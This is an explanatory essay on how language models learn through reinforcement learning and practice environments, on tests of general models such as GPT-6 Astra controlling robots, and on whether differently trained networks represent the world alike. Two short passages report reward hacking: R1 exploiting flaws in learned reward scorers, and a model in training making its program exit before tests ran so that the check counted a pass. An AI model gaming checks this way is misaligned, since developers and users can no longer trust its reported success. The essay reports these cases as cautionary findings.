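Language models can also practise without a generated world, using mathematics problems with known answers, because a program can check each attempt. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and said that its results kept improving with more reinforcement learning. OpenAI did not explain the training in detail, but four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek explained its own version in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

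### One group of eight answers

Suppose the problem is how long a glass takes to fall from a table 75 centimetres high, to the nearest hundredth of a second. The correct answer is 0.39. One round of training on this problem goes as follows:

1. The model writes eight answers, each with its own reasoning. They differ because the model picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has learned.
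2. A program compares each final answer with 0.39. Two are right and get a reward of 1, while the other six get 0.
3. The training program calculates the mean reward, 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation, √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433.
4. It gives each answer an advantage, (reward − mean) / standard deviation. That is (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73 for a right answer and (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58 for a wrong one.
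5. It adjusts the model to make the tokens in the right answers more probable and those in the wrong answers less probable, in proportion to the advantage.

The training program also limits how far one round can change the model. DeepSeek used groups of 16 answers rather than eight.

If only one of the eight answers had been right, its advantage would have been about +2.65, so a rare success has more influence than a common one. If all eight had been right, or all wrong, every reward would have equalled the mean and the model would have learned nothing. Practice problems therefore have to be ones the model solves only some of the time.

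The advantage applies to the whole answer. If the model made two mistakes that cancelled out, training would reinforce both of them.

### What R1-Zero learned

DeepSeek applied this method to a language model that it had pretrained on nearly 15 trillion tokens. It did not first show the model examples of how to reason through a problem. The model, called R1-Zero, made about 5.3 million attempts during training. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. When it attempted each problem 16 times and gave its most common answer, it scored 86.7 per cent. Newer models have passed these scores, but the experiment is still useful because DeepSeek published the method.

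R1-Zero's answers also grew longer during training. It began to check its work and try other approaches, and at one point it suddenly used the word "wait" much more often. Nobody had programmed these behaviors. The model may have picked them up in pretraining, since people on the web also check their work and change their minds in writing, and trial and error may then have reinforced them because they led to more correct answers.

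The program checked only the final answer and the layout, so nothing rewarded clear reasoning, and R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese. It also remained weak at writing and general questions. For its successor, R1, DeepSeek added thousands of readable examples and several more stages of training. No program can check whether an essay is good, so DeepSeek trained other networks to score answers of that kind. R1 exploited flaws in those scores when it trained on them for too long, so DeepSeek used them for only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final reinforcement learning stage.

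Turing's point about rewards also applies to R1-Zero. Each right-or-wrong verdict in its training carried at most one bit of information, so all 5.3 million would fit in less than a megabyte. That is very little to learn mathematics from, so most of the mathematics it used must have come from pretraining.

### New abilities or better use of old ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. In April 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared models before and after this training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but when both were given hundreds of attempts, the original models solved more problems at least once. Training had apparently made the models concentrate on a few approaches that usually worked and abandon others that worked occasionally.

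A month later, researchers at NVIDIA reported the opposite for a small model they had trained for longer and on more varied tasks. On some logic puzzles, the original model failed no matter how many attempts it made, while the trained one nearly always succeeded.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) may explain the difference. The researchers controlled exactly what the models saw in pretraining. Reinforcement learning extended what a model could solve in 128 attempts only if pretraining had left room for improvement and the practice problems were difficult but not out of reach.

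Whether training adds new abilities or strengthens existing ones matters less for long tasks. If a model gets each step of a 20-step task right half the time, it will complete the task about once in a million attempts. If practice raises its success rate on each step to 95 per cent, it will complete the task more than a third of the time. Even if practice only made the model better at steps it already knew, the ability to complete the task is new for practical purposes.

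### The argument that human data is a ceiling

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that AI should learn mainly from its own experience. David Silver led the work on DeepMind's AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. They give two reasons. First, developers have used up, or soon will, most of the high-quality human data that could improve a strong system. Second, even an unlimited supply of human data couldn't contain theorems and technologies that people have not yet discovered.

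Silver and Sutton suggest that a system trained to imitate human reasoning five thousand years ago might have explained physical events in terms of spirits, and one trained three hundred years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People moved from one view to the next by making predictions and comparing them with what happened, and Silver and Sutton think a machine must be able to do the same.

They also object to rewards based on an expert's opinion of an answer. If experts judge a cake recipe only by reading it, they can't reward a good recipe that none of them would have chosen, but someone who eats the cake can. They would rather base rewards on consequences, such as exam results, energy use or a patient's heart rate. They also want agents to learn over months or years instead of starting afresh with each conversation.

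Their main example is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more, with a program checking every step. This is good evidence that practice can produce far more examples than people have written, but weaker evidence that human data is unnecessary, because DeepMind had first trained AlphaProof's network on code and mathematical text.

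The argument about undiscovered theorems also assumes that a system can't discover anything new by combining ideas already in its data. A model that has read two papers nobody has read together might notice something that neither author knew. But it would still need a proof checker or an experiment to find out whether the idea was right.

### Starting without human data

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, takes the argument further than the essay. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin of Sequoia Capital, which has invested in the company, describe a "superlearner" that would learn everything from basic movements to scientific discoveries through the consequences of its own actions, with no pretraining or imitation. NVIDIA, which is helping to design the company's computing systems, quotes Silver as saying that researchers have largely solved the "easier problem"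 of building systems that know what people know. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports a valuation of $5 billion.

The usual objection is that trial and error needs a pretrained model to start from. An untrained language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would produce a particular three-token answer about once in 10^15 attempts. Nearly every group of answers would be entirely wrong, so the advantages would be zero and the model would not improve. Even pretrained models can be too weak. DeepSeek reported that its early attempts with smaller models brought no meaningful gain on AIME problems.

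Silver's best counterexample is Go. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero, which was trained without any human games, won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. But Go is unusually suited to learning from scratch, because even two players who move at random will eventually finish a game and one of them will win, whereas typing at random will not produce a proof or a working web page. Ineffable therefore needs a series of tasks that starts with ones a beginner can sometimes do by accident, and Huang and Lin's phrase "a world built to teach it" suggests that Ineffable plans to build such a series.

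Sutton has co-founded a separate company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they believe that the real world is far more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting what it has learned. Ineffable's plan is hard to reconcile with that belief, since an agent trained in a simulated world can learn only what its builders, or their software, put there.

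Core Automation, founded by the former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek, is also interested in systems that keep learning, but it wants learning algorithms that go beyond both pretraining and reinforcement learning, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*. Axios (2026) reported in August that the company was seeking up to $500 million. Flapping Airplanes, which has raised $180 million, also wants to replace current training methods. It estimates that people learn from 100,000 to a million times less data than today's models, according to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*. These sums show that investors take the criticism of pretraining seriously, but not that any of the alternatives work.

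### Where models get their experience

Code and mathematics came first because they are the easiest to check. A developer can run a program against tests, or use a proof checker to verify each line of a formal proof. Models can still pass these checks without solving the problem. OpenAI reported in 2025 that a model in training had learned to make its program exit before the tests ran, which the scoring software counted as a pass.

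In training for computer use, the model receives a screenshot or a text description of the screen and responds with a click or typed text. If the task is to refund a customer in a copy of an online shop, a program can then check the shop's database to see whether the right customer got the right amount. Developers use copies because a model early in training would refund the wrong people thousands of times on the real site.

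Simulated workplaces combine many such tasks. TheAgentCompany, which researchers led by Carnegie Mellon University built in 2024, imitates a small software firm with shared files, project-management software and a chat system where language models play the colleagues. An agent can finish some of its 175 tasks only by asking a colleague for missing information, and programs award points for partial progress. The researchers built it to test agents, but developers can also train agents in similar environments. Such training is difficult for most office work because there is no database entry showing whether someone did it well.

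Games offer more variety than offices and are safer than the real world. DeepMind's SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, plays three-dimensional games through the screen, keyboard and mouse. DeepMind built it on Gemini, its language model, and first trained it on recordings of people playing. In a new game, Gemini then suggested tasks and scored SIMA 2's attempts, and DeepMind used those attempts to train the next version. SIMA 2 could improve this way without further human recordings, although Gemini had itself learned from an enormous amount of human data.

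General Intuition, a start-up that came out of the clip-sharing service Medal, has game data from Medal's users, who upload about two billion clips a year. Many of the clips include a record of the player's actions, whereas Genie had to infer actions from the video. People tend to share their best and worst moments, so the clips probably include many situations that are rare in ordinary play. A model trained on them still learns from recordings of the players' experience rather than from its own trial and error.

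### Simulating a computer in text

Agents that practise on real software need thousands of computers, accounts and websites. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba, replaces these with a language model that predicts what the software would do. It covers seven kinds of environment, including command lines, web search, programming projects and Android phones, and it represents screens as text rather than pixels. At each turn it predicts

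ô_next = f(c, observations so far, actions so far)

where c describes the environment and its starting state, and ô_next is the predicted response to the latest action. If an agent taps "Buy Now" on a phone, the model writes the contents of the checkout page. This is a world model in the reinforcement learning sense, though it contains no pixels and no physics engine.

Alibaba collected more than ten million records of agents and people using software. It continued a language model's pretraining on some of these records, then trained the model to reason before predicting what would happen. Finally, it used reinforcement learning to reward accurate predictions.

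The developers can also specify unusual conditions. In one example, they describe a computer with only two gigabytes of free disk space. When the agent tries to install a large program, the model has to let the download finish and then report that the disk is full. A simulated search engine can return only part of the information, so the agent has to search again.

Alibaba reports that agents trained partly in these simulations did better than agents trained only in real environments. The simulations did not need to be very accurate, because developers could choose conditions that exposed an agent's weaknesses. Alibaba also found that learning to predict environments first helped agents act in them, with gains on seven agent tests.

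A simulator made from a language model can be wrong in ways that real software can't. It might report that a faulty program ran correctly, or generate a fake web page that supports a false answer. An agent could learn to rely on such errors, as Ha and Schmidhuber's controller did in Doom. Sutton and Javed object more broadly, calling training on synthetic data "a big mistake".

### Learning a game without instructions

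Most of these methods prepare a model for tasks that its developers chose. ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, measures how well a system learns something its developers did not prepare it for. It consists of simple turn-based games with no instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying actions, and then win. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, so the score accounts for how many actions a system needs. People can solve all the games, but the best model at release scored 0.50 per cent.

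In July OpenAI said the testing software was partly to blame. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that its model GPT-5.6 Sol did much better when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations.

ARC Prize now tests models with two harnesses. On its Standard harness, where a model can carry forward only the notes it writes, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. On the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own context management, it scored 99.9 per cent.

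| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With OpenAI's context management, Astra nearly completed the test even with no extra reasoning. Its main difficulty on the Standard harness seems to have been keeping track of what it had already learned. With context management and the maximum reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96 per cent of levels. These scores leave later models almost no room to improve on the Provider Adapter harness.

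Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports complaints that the higher score depends on software built around OpenAI's features. Such dependence is a good reason not to compare the score with other companies' scores on the Standard harness. It matters less to whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game, and even 62.7 per cent is a very large rise from 0.50 per cent in six months.

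On the Standard harness, Astra noted its planned moves in its own shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote small programs that simulated each game, searched for a solution and compared their predictions with what happened. Astra could write these simulators while playing because it could already program, whereas Ha and Schmidhuber's network had to learn its one scene of Doom from recordings.

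This is some of the strongest evidence that a model that starts with text and code can go on to learn from its own actions. The history of the test also supports this. In 2025, Tufa Labs won a preview contest with a small network that learned during play and used no language model. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the same group had won with a small language model that treated each game as a programming problem. However, OpenAI has not published how it trained Astra, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the model's success came from text and how much from practice, possibly on similar games.

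The games also suit a language model. Each screen is a grid of coloured cells that software can write out as text, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and nothing changes until the player moves. ARC Prize says that the result is not proof of AGI and that the games lack the complexity of the real world. Astra's parameters do not change while it plays, so whatever it works out about one game is lost unless someone saves its notes. Silver and Sutton, by contrast, want an agent to keep learning for years.

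## Language, video and robot data compared on the same robot tasks

The games in ARC-AGI-3 pause until the player acts, but a falling glass keeps falling while a robot's controller computes its next action. Moving objects with a robot arm is therefore a harder test for a model that started with text and code. A developer can build a controller on an image-and-text model or a video model, or can connect the arm to a general model such as GPT-6 Astra, which issues commands or writes a program. All of these systems can be tested on the same tasks, and a simulator can check from the positions of the objects whether, for example, a glass is on a tray. The results measure only physical skill, so they don't show which approach would be better at other work, such as drafting a contract.

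### Controllers built on video models

A vision-language-action model learns p(a | o, l), the probability of actions a, given camera images o and an instruction l. Such models, including RT-2, learn what a glass looks like from the web and how to move one mostly from robot recordings.

A world-action model starts from a pretrained video generator and predicts the coming frames, o′, together with the actions:

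p(o′, a | o, l) = p(o′ | o, l) × p(a | o, o′, l)

A model that generates video and robot actions together has to learn two things. The first is ordinary video prediction, which it can learn from footage of anything. The second is which actions would probably turn the current frames into the predicted ones, which it has to learn from recordings that include actions. Given an instruction to move a glass away from the edge of a table, the model generates a short video of the gripper doing so, along with the matching movements. Such a model might need less robot data because it has already learned much of video prediction from the web.

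NVIDIA's DreamZero (February 2026) has 14 billion parameters and learned from about 500 hours of teleoperation. After each block of movements, real camera frames replace the ones the model predicted, so errors in the video do not build up. NVIDIA reported that, on real robots, DreamZero generalized to new tasks and places more than twice as well as the best vision-language-action models. Adding 10 to 20 minutes of video from people or other robots, with no action data, improved its results on unseen tasks by over 40 per cent.

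Generating video is slow, so even after much optimization DreamZero revises its movements only about seven times a second. NVIDIA lists two graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each for running it, while π0.5 needs a little over 8 gigabytes.

In mimic-video (December 2025), a smaller network reads the actions from a video model's internal representation of a half-formed plan, so the video model does not have to finish its video. The paper reports that this approach needed a tenth as much robot data as a comparable vision-language-action model. For Cosmos Policy (January 2026), NVIDIA retrained a two-billion-parameter video generator to output actions in slots meant for video frames. It had the highest average score on a set of real-world tasks for two-armed robots, ahead of vision-language-action models trained on the same demonstrations.

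DreamZero's team trained some competitors on the same robot recordings, but the competitors had only about three billion parameters, so model size may partly explain DreamZero's lead. Size is a less likely explanation for Cosmos Policy's lead, since it is a small model. None of the three teams equalized what the models had learned from the web beforehand, which would be hard to do because there is no obvious way to compare amounts of captions with hours of footage.

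### One set of 120 tasks

NVIDIA's simulated benchmark RoboLab-120 tests both kinds of controller on the same tasks. Its visual tasks depend on recognizing an object's colour, size or type, and its procedural tasks involve actions such as stacking objects or turning them the right way round. The table shows success rates from NVIDIA's leaderboard in November 2026.

| Controller | Type | Parameters | All tasks | Visual | Procedural |
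|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiMind v0.5 | Vision-language-action | 8 billion | 49.2% | 40.7% | 43.6% |
| Praxis-1 | World-action | 27.3 billion | 46.2% | 38.3% | 40.0% |
| FLUX 3 Action | World-action | 7 billion | 42.9% | 35.6% | 35.9% |
| HiDream-O1-Embodied | Vision-language-action | 6 billion | 39.9% | 26.7% | 29.5% |
| Cosmos3-Nano-Policy | World-action | 16 billion | 36.8% | 26.1% | 27.3% |
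| π0.5 | Vision-language-action | 3.3 billion | 28.0% | 23.8% | 21.8% |
| DreamZero | World-action | 14 billion | 25.7% | 17.5% | 26.4% |
| π0 | Vision-language-action | 3.3 billion | 5.0% | 1.9% | 0.5% |

The best vision-language-action model scored three points higher than the best world-action model. That gap could be chance, and scores vary far more within each type, so neither type has a clear lead. The models also differ greatly in size, and the leaderboard does not list their training data. The top robot model, Lakeside, scored 51.0 per cent with five billion parameters, but NVIDIA lists it as a separate type, "LWM".

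DreamZero did about as well as π0.5 here. It had a twofold advantage in its developers' own tests, but those used a different robot and different tasks. π0.5 did better on the visual tasks, as might be expected because it was first trained on captioned pictures. DreamZero's lead on the procedural tasks is small and could be due to chance. The top two models don't show this split, since BiMind is slightly ahead of Praxis-1 on both kinds of task.

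Some developers combine the two. Li Auto's *ME-Brain-1.0* (2026) extends a vision-language-action model with a network that predicts changes near the gripper. The system scored well above π0.5 on another benchmark, RoboDojo, but it also has a new kind of memory, so the gain doesn't show how much prediction contributes.

### GPT-6 Astra on the same tasks

Researchers at NVIDIA then tried Astra on RoboLab-120 without training it on robot data. The result became widely known in November 2026, when Shao reported that OpenAI had disbanded its separate robotics team. *Pretraining Knows What, Simulation Teaches How* (2026) cites the study as *Astranomy*, by J. X. Yang, A. Khetan and S. Zhang.

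unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026) gives the most detailed account. An "agentic" version of Astra, running in a continuous session of OpenAI's coding tool Codex, succeeded 74.8 per cent of the time. A "direct" version succeeded 66.3 per cent of the time. The agentic version used 30.9 million tokens for each successful task, at a cost of about $36.40, compared with $1.96 for the direct version. Those extra 8.5 percentage points therefore cost nearly 19 times as much per success.

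The often-quoted 51.0 per cent for specialized models is Lakeside's score on the leaderboard, which NVIDIA's researchers did not test themselves. They ran Cosmos3-Nano-Policy and π0.5, which scored 36.8 and 28.0 per cent. Astra's lead over those two is larger and better supported.

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), by a separate group, reports lower scores for Astra on RoboLab, 57.1 per cent with a standard budget and 69.2 per cent with ten times that budget. It cautions that the comparison with robot models does not equalize the cost of running them. Astra's score varies by almost 18 points with the software and the budget, but even its lowest score is above Lakeside's.

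Astra is not the only general model that can do this. Another agent, AMP1, scored 86.0 per cent on NVIDIA's leaderboard. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that program robots, reports that AMP1 uses Google's Gemini 4 Argon and had no ready-made skills for grasping or placing. It did have depth images, according to the leaderboard, whereas Lakeside had only ordinary colour images and the robot's own readings.

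Astra does much worse on tasks that need precision. In the first test on RoboDojo, which has 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, it succeeded 22.48 per cent of the time, compared with 19.34 per cent for DM0.5, the best robot model. But *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) also shows that on precision tasks Astra succeeded 4.00 per cent of the time and DM0.5 16.75 per cent. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* notes that Astra's first place depended on the mix of tasks, since it was good at tasks that need some knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest number. Without the "Open" category, where Astra succeeded 31 per cent of the time and DM0.5 only 2 per cent, DM0.5 would have led by 23.7 to 20.4 per cent.

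### What the software does and what Astra does

unwire.hk does not say which tools NVIDIA gave the agentic version. The division of labour is clearer in a study from Tsinghua University and other institutions by Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *JustRUA*, who ran Astra on RoboDojo. Their starting point was the benchmark's official harness, the software that connects the model to the robot, which works as follows:

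1. Astra receives the instruction and a description of the task and how the benchmark scores it.
2. It sees pictures from three cameras and the measured positions of both arms. It does not receive depth, the positions of objects or the score.
3. It chooses a position, an angle and an opening for either gripper.
4. A conventional planning program, CuRobo, works out how the joints should move to get there.
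5. Astra sees new pictures and learns how far the gripper ended up from its target.

To handle a glass, Astra has to find it in the images, estimate its position in three dimensions, choose how to grip it and notice if it slips. A planner works out the joint angles. RT-2 also left the joints to other software.

Other agents write a program instead of issuing one command at a time. The program can call functions that outline an object in a picture, estimate its position or choose a grasp, and some of those functions are trained neural networks. In an example from *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026), an agent that wrote code made 6 calls to the model to do a task that took 17 with single commands. If a grasp fails, the agent can inspect the pictures from before and after, find the faulty line and run the program again.

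### Whether borrowed tools do the hard part

Wang and colleagues raised Astra's score on 111 RoboDojo trials from 29.7 to 50.3 out of 100 by giving it better tools, without changing the model. Keeping all the earlier pictures and stopping each movement after about 0.8 seconds, so that Astra could look again, brought the score to 38.0. Adding grip readings and depth images raised it only to 42.4. But in one group of 42 trials, the depth images cut the number of times the gripper closed on nothing from 41 to 16, even when another network had estimated the depth from ordinary pictures and was wrong by tens of centimetres. The score reached 50.3 when the researchers let Astra calculate three-dimensional positions with code and removed the limit on its number of decisions.

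Some aids did not help. The score fell when the researchers drew suggested grasps on the pictures, and Astra did no better with longer reasoning than with the medium setting.

The effect also appears on real robots. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a Robocurve experiment in which Astra had to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and took a median of 16.6 minutes. With tools that let it adjust the speed and send several commands at once, it succeeded in all 10 and took a median of 4 minutes, and the average cost fell from $164.34 to $12.72.

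However, the tools do little to help a weaker model. In the evaluation where Astra succeeded on 22.48 per cent of RoboDojo trials, GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, succeeded on 0.88 per cent. In *ManipScope* (2026), another set of simulated tasks, Astra succeeded in 185 of 240 trials and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 58. Such large differences between models suggest that the planner does not handle the hardest part of the tasks.

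The hardest part, coordinating the fingers of a robot hand, may still be beyond all of them, and a planner that moves a gripper to a point in space is little help with it. Laurente-Ticong also reports on a simulated test in which nine general models wrote code for a humanoid robot with three-fingered hands, while a separate controller kept it balanced. None of the models got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed only five dishes in the rack. Whenever a model put a box on a shelf, the robot had pressed the box between its palms without using its fingers. The Galbot Team's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) similarly found that Astra struggled to coordinate finger contacts when turning objects in a robot hand.

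### GPT-5.1 and the toy penguin

In *Embodied GPT-5.1*, Spinelli and Martins (2026) gave an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.1, far fewer tools. At the University of São Paulo, they connected it to a small two-wheeled robot with a camera and asked it to find and touch a toy penguin. After each picture, the model could move the robot forwards or backwards for a chosen time or turn it by a chosen angle. The model kept all the earlier pictures and its own notes.

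In one run the robot drove 60 centimetres towards the penguin, which then disappeared from view. GPT-5.1 wrote that the penguin was probably now to its left, and turned 25 degrees that way. Later it lost the penguin again, mistook another one in the distance for its target and set off towards that one.

The robot touched the penguin in four of five trials. In the fifth it got stuck against a table leg, which it had no sensor to detect. When the task was to knock the penguin over, it succeeded in two of five trials, reached the penguin without toppling it in one, and never found it in the other two. It also approached in a spiral, because the model kept driving forwards before it had turned to face the penguin.

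Spinelli and Martins see the results as signs of a world model and as a challenge to the view that intelligence needs a body. Ten trials are not enough to support the first claim. They also did not test a simple rule, such as turning towards the side where the penguin was last visible, which might have done as well. The trials do show that a model with no robot body of its own can steer one well enough to finish a simple task, which is evidence against the strongest forms of Brooks's argument. Spinelli and Martins describe GPT-5.1 as trained only on text and images, but OpenAI has not published enough about its training data for outsiders to check.

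### Simulation and the factory floor

NVIDIA says that rankings in the RoboLab simulator correlate strongly with those on RoboArena, a test with real robots. This is useful evidence that RoboLab measures skills that matter on real robots, but the rankings can match even if every controller succeeds less often on real robots than in simulation. A correlation among trained robot controllers also might not hold for agents that write code.

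Astra has also worked on real robot arms, completing 19 of 20 trials in a block-placement test cited by *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026). But these are tabletop tasks, and real workplaces are full of things nobody thought to simulate. Understanding Robots describes a company whose walking robot could handle almost every surface, but not a very high-friction carpet. None of the tests described here took place in a working factory, so this objection is still unanswered.

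### Slow answers

In NVIDIA's study, the direct version of Astra took an average of 18.56 seconds per decision, while the robot models took milliseconds. Astra is therefore too slow for tasks that need a quick reaction, such as catching a falling glass. This weakness is easy to miss in RoboDojo because its time limit counts steps of movement and doesn't include the time Astra spends thinking between them. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) reports that an average RoboDojo trial took 28 minutes and a task on a real robot took about 20 minutes.

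Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, says in Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that Astra is far too large to run on a robot, and that a robot would need a smaller model in case its internet connection failed. Guanya Shi of Carnegie Mellon University also expects robots to keep small specialized models on board, according to unwire.hk.

A general model can reduce the delay by writing a program that the robot then runs on its own, or by leaving the fast movements to a robot model. The Galbot Team had Astra prepare the scene and π0.5 carry out the movement, and together they succeeded 48 per cent of the time on part of RoboDojo. Such arrangements may suit tasks like unpacking a box, where a pause does no harm. But if the robot model does all the fast work, the result comes from combining the two approaches and doesn't show that text works better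 than robot data.

### Data from the workplace

Russ Tedrake, a professor at MIT, says that robotics companies have experience from robots already working in factories, which AI laboratories may lack. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*, interprets this to mean that general datasets cannot reproduce physical data from a particular site. Tedrake also runs a robotics company, Walden Robotics, so he has a stake in this, but the point is reasonable because no web page records how slippery one factory's parts are or how worn its grippers have become.

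It is less clear how much of this data a general model needs. *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra* (2026) reports that giving Astra a complete description of a simulated robot's shape and cameras cut its average time for a task by 57 per cent. Pictures from earlier attempts, with a record of the actions, cut it by 69 per cent. In 12 trials with a real robot that had to press a button, the description and the simulated experience each roughly halved the time. Local information evidently matters, as Tedrake says, but Astra used it by reading it, without further training. The button-pressing trials give little indication of whether a few pages of notes would be enough for a job such as fitting a stiff cable.

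More specialized data can also narrow the gap by improving the robot models. On RoboMME, a set of tasks that require memory, Astra succeeded in 737 of 800 trials, or 92.1 per cent, compared with 60.8 per cent for the best robot model on the leaderboard. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) notes that the robot model's developers reached 75.5 per cent with nine times more training data.

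### What a fair comparison would hold constant

All the results for Astra compare whole systems. They are useful for choosing a controller but do not isolate the effect of starting with text, partly because OpenAI has not disclosed what Astra was trained on. The jump in performance from GPT-5.5 to Astra could come from better spatial reasoning, which also shows in Astra's 3D modelling, or from robot data that OpenAI has not mentioned.

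A fair test of the systems would give each of them:

- the same tasks, starting positions and number of attempts, since the Galbot Team's small RoboLab comparison allowed Astra to try again;
- the same cameras, including depth if any system gets it;
- the same planner and perception tools, for robot models as well as general ones;
- a limit on total time and cost that includes thinking;
- a written instruction that states every condition for success.

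The last condition matters because, in an analysis cited in the survey by Li and colleagues, about a quarter of failed trials involved either a success condition missing from the instruction or a check that contradicted the instruction.

The test would also need many trials. NVIDIA calculates that 1,030 trials are enough to estimate a success rate of about 90 per cent to within two percentage points, and says that most published benchmarks use too few to tell two controllers apart. Robocurve's experiment ran ten trials per task, which can reveal only very large differences.

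To test the starting points themselves, a developer would have to train new models. These could have the same size and computing budget, but the developer would train one first on text and captioned images, another on video, and a third on recordings of physical work. The developer would then train each model on the same few hundred hours of robot data and test it on the same unfamiliar tasks.

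## Whether models trained on different data come to represent the world alike

Training several large models from scratch to compare text, video and robot data would be very expensive. Comparing the latent representations of existing models is much cheaper. If a network trained on text and one trained on pictures represent things in the same way, the choice of starting data matters less, and a developer might as well begin with the cheapest.

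### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The best-known case for this idea is *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues at MIT, 2024), which proposed that neural networks with different training data, modalities and objectives are approaching one shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. A photograph of a glass and a caption for it are like two shadows of the same glass, so networks that model either kind of data well enough should form similar representations of what produced the data.

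Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence. First, few representations work for many tasks at once, so fewer are available to general networks than to specialized ones. Second, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Third, networks tend towards simple solutions, and this tendency may grow with size, which would keep large networks from developing complicated representations of their own.

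They also prove a version of the claim for an idealized world. Some networks learn by judging whether two observations, a and b, occurred close together in time. With enough data, the similarity between such a network's representations of a and b approaches, apart from a constant,

log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together, and P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities. Suppose 1 per cent of observations show a glass, 2 per cent show a table, and 0.1 per cent of nearby pairs combine a glass with a table. That is five times as many pairs as chance would produce, and log 5 is about 1.61. If every event leaves exactly one picture and one sentence, a network will arrive at 1.61 from either.

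Real pictures and sentences do not correspond exactly. Huh and colleagues point out that words can hardly convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and that a picture can hardly convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". For colour, however, they show that counting which colours occur near each other in real pictures gives roughly the same layout of colours as text-only models learn.

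### Counting shared neighbours

Researchers can't compare two networks' numbers directly, because one network may use 768 numbers for a picture and another 4,096 for a caption. Instead, Huh and colleagues tested whether the networks place the same items close together. Their measure, mutual nearest-neighbour alignment, is

|S_image ∩ S_text| / k

where S_image contains the k pictures closest to a given picture in the image network, S_text contains the k captions closest to its caption in the language model, and the top line counts the items in both.

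For example, suppose a photograph of a glass belongs to a numbered collection of captioned pictures, and k is 5. In the image network, the pictures closest to the photograph are numbers 3, 8, 12, 20 and 41. In the language model, the captions closest to the photograph's caption are numbers 8, 15, 20, 33 and 47. The lists share numbers 8 and 20, so the score is 2/5, or 0.4. The score for the two networks is the average over the whole collection, and a score of 1 means that their neighbours always match.

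Unrelated networks score slightly above zero by chance. In a collection of n pairs, each caption in a random list has a k/(n − 1) chance of matching a picture in the other list, so the expected score is also k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 for k = 10 and n = 1,000.

Huh and colleagues compared language models with image networks by measuring how many of an item's ten nearest neighbours they shared, using 1,024 captioned Wikipedia pictures. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours matched those of the image networks. More detailed captions also raised the scores. The highest score was about 0.16, which is some 16 times chance but still means that the networks shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining difference is mostly noise or a sign of poor alignment.

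### How size can inflate agreement

An alignment score may rise with the size of the networks for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* how this can happen with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure that compares the similarities among all items, both close and distant.

Wider networks, which use more numbers to represent each item, score higher on CKA by chance. If two networks each assigned 1,000 random numbers to each of 1,000 items, their uncorrected CKA score would be about 0.5 out of 1. Counting the nearest neighbours that two networks share largely avoids this problem, because the score expected by chance depends only on the number of neighbours considered for each item (k) and the number of items (n).

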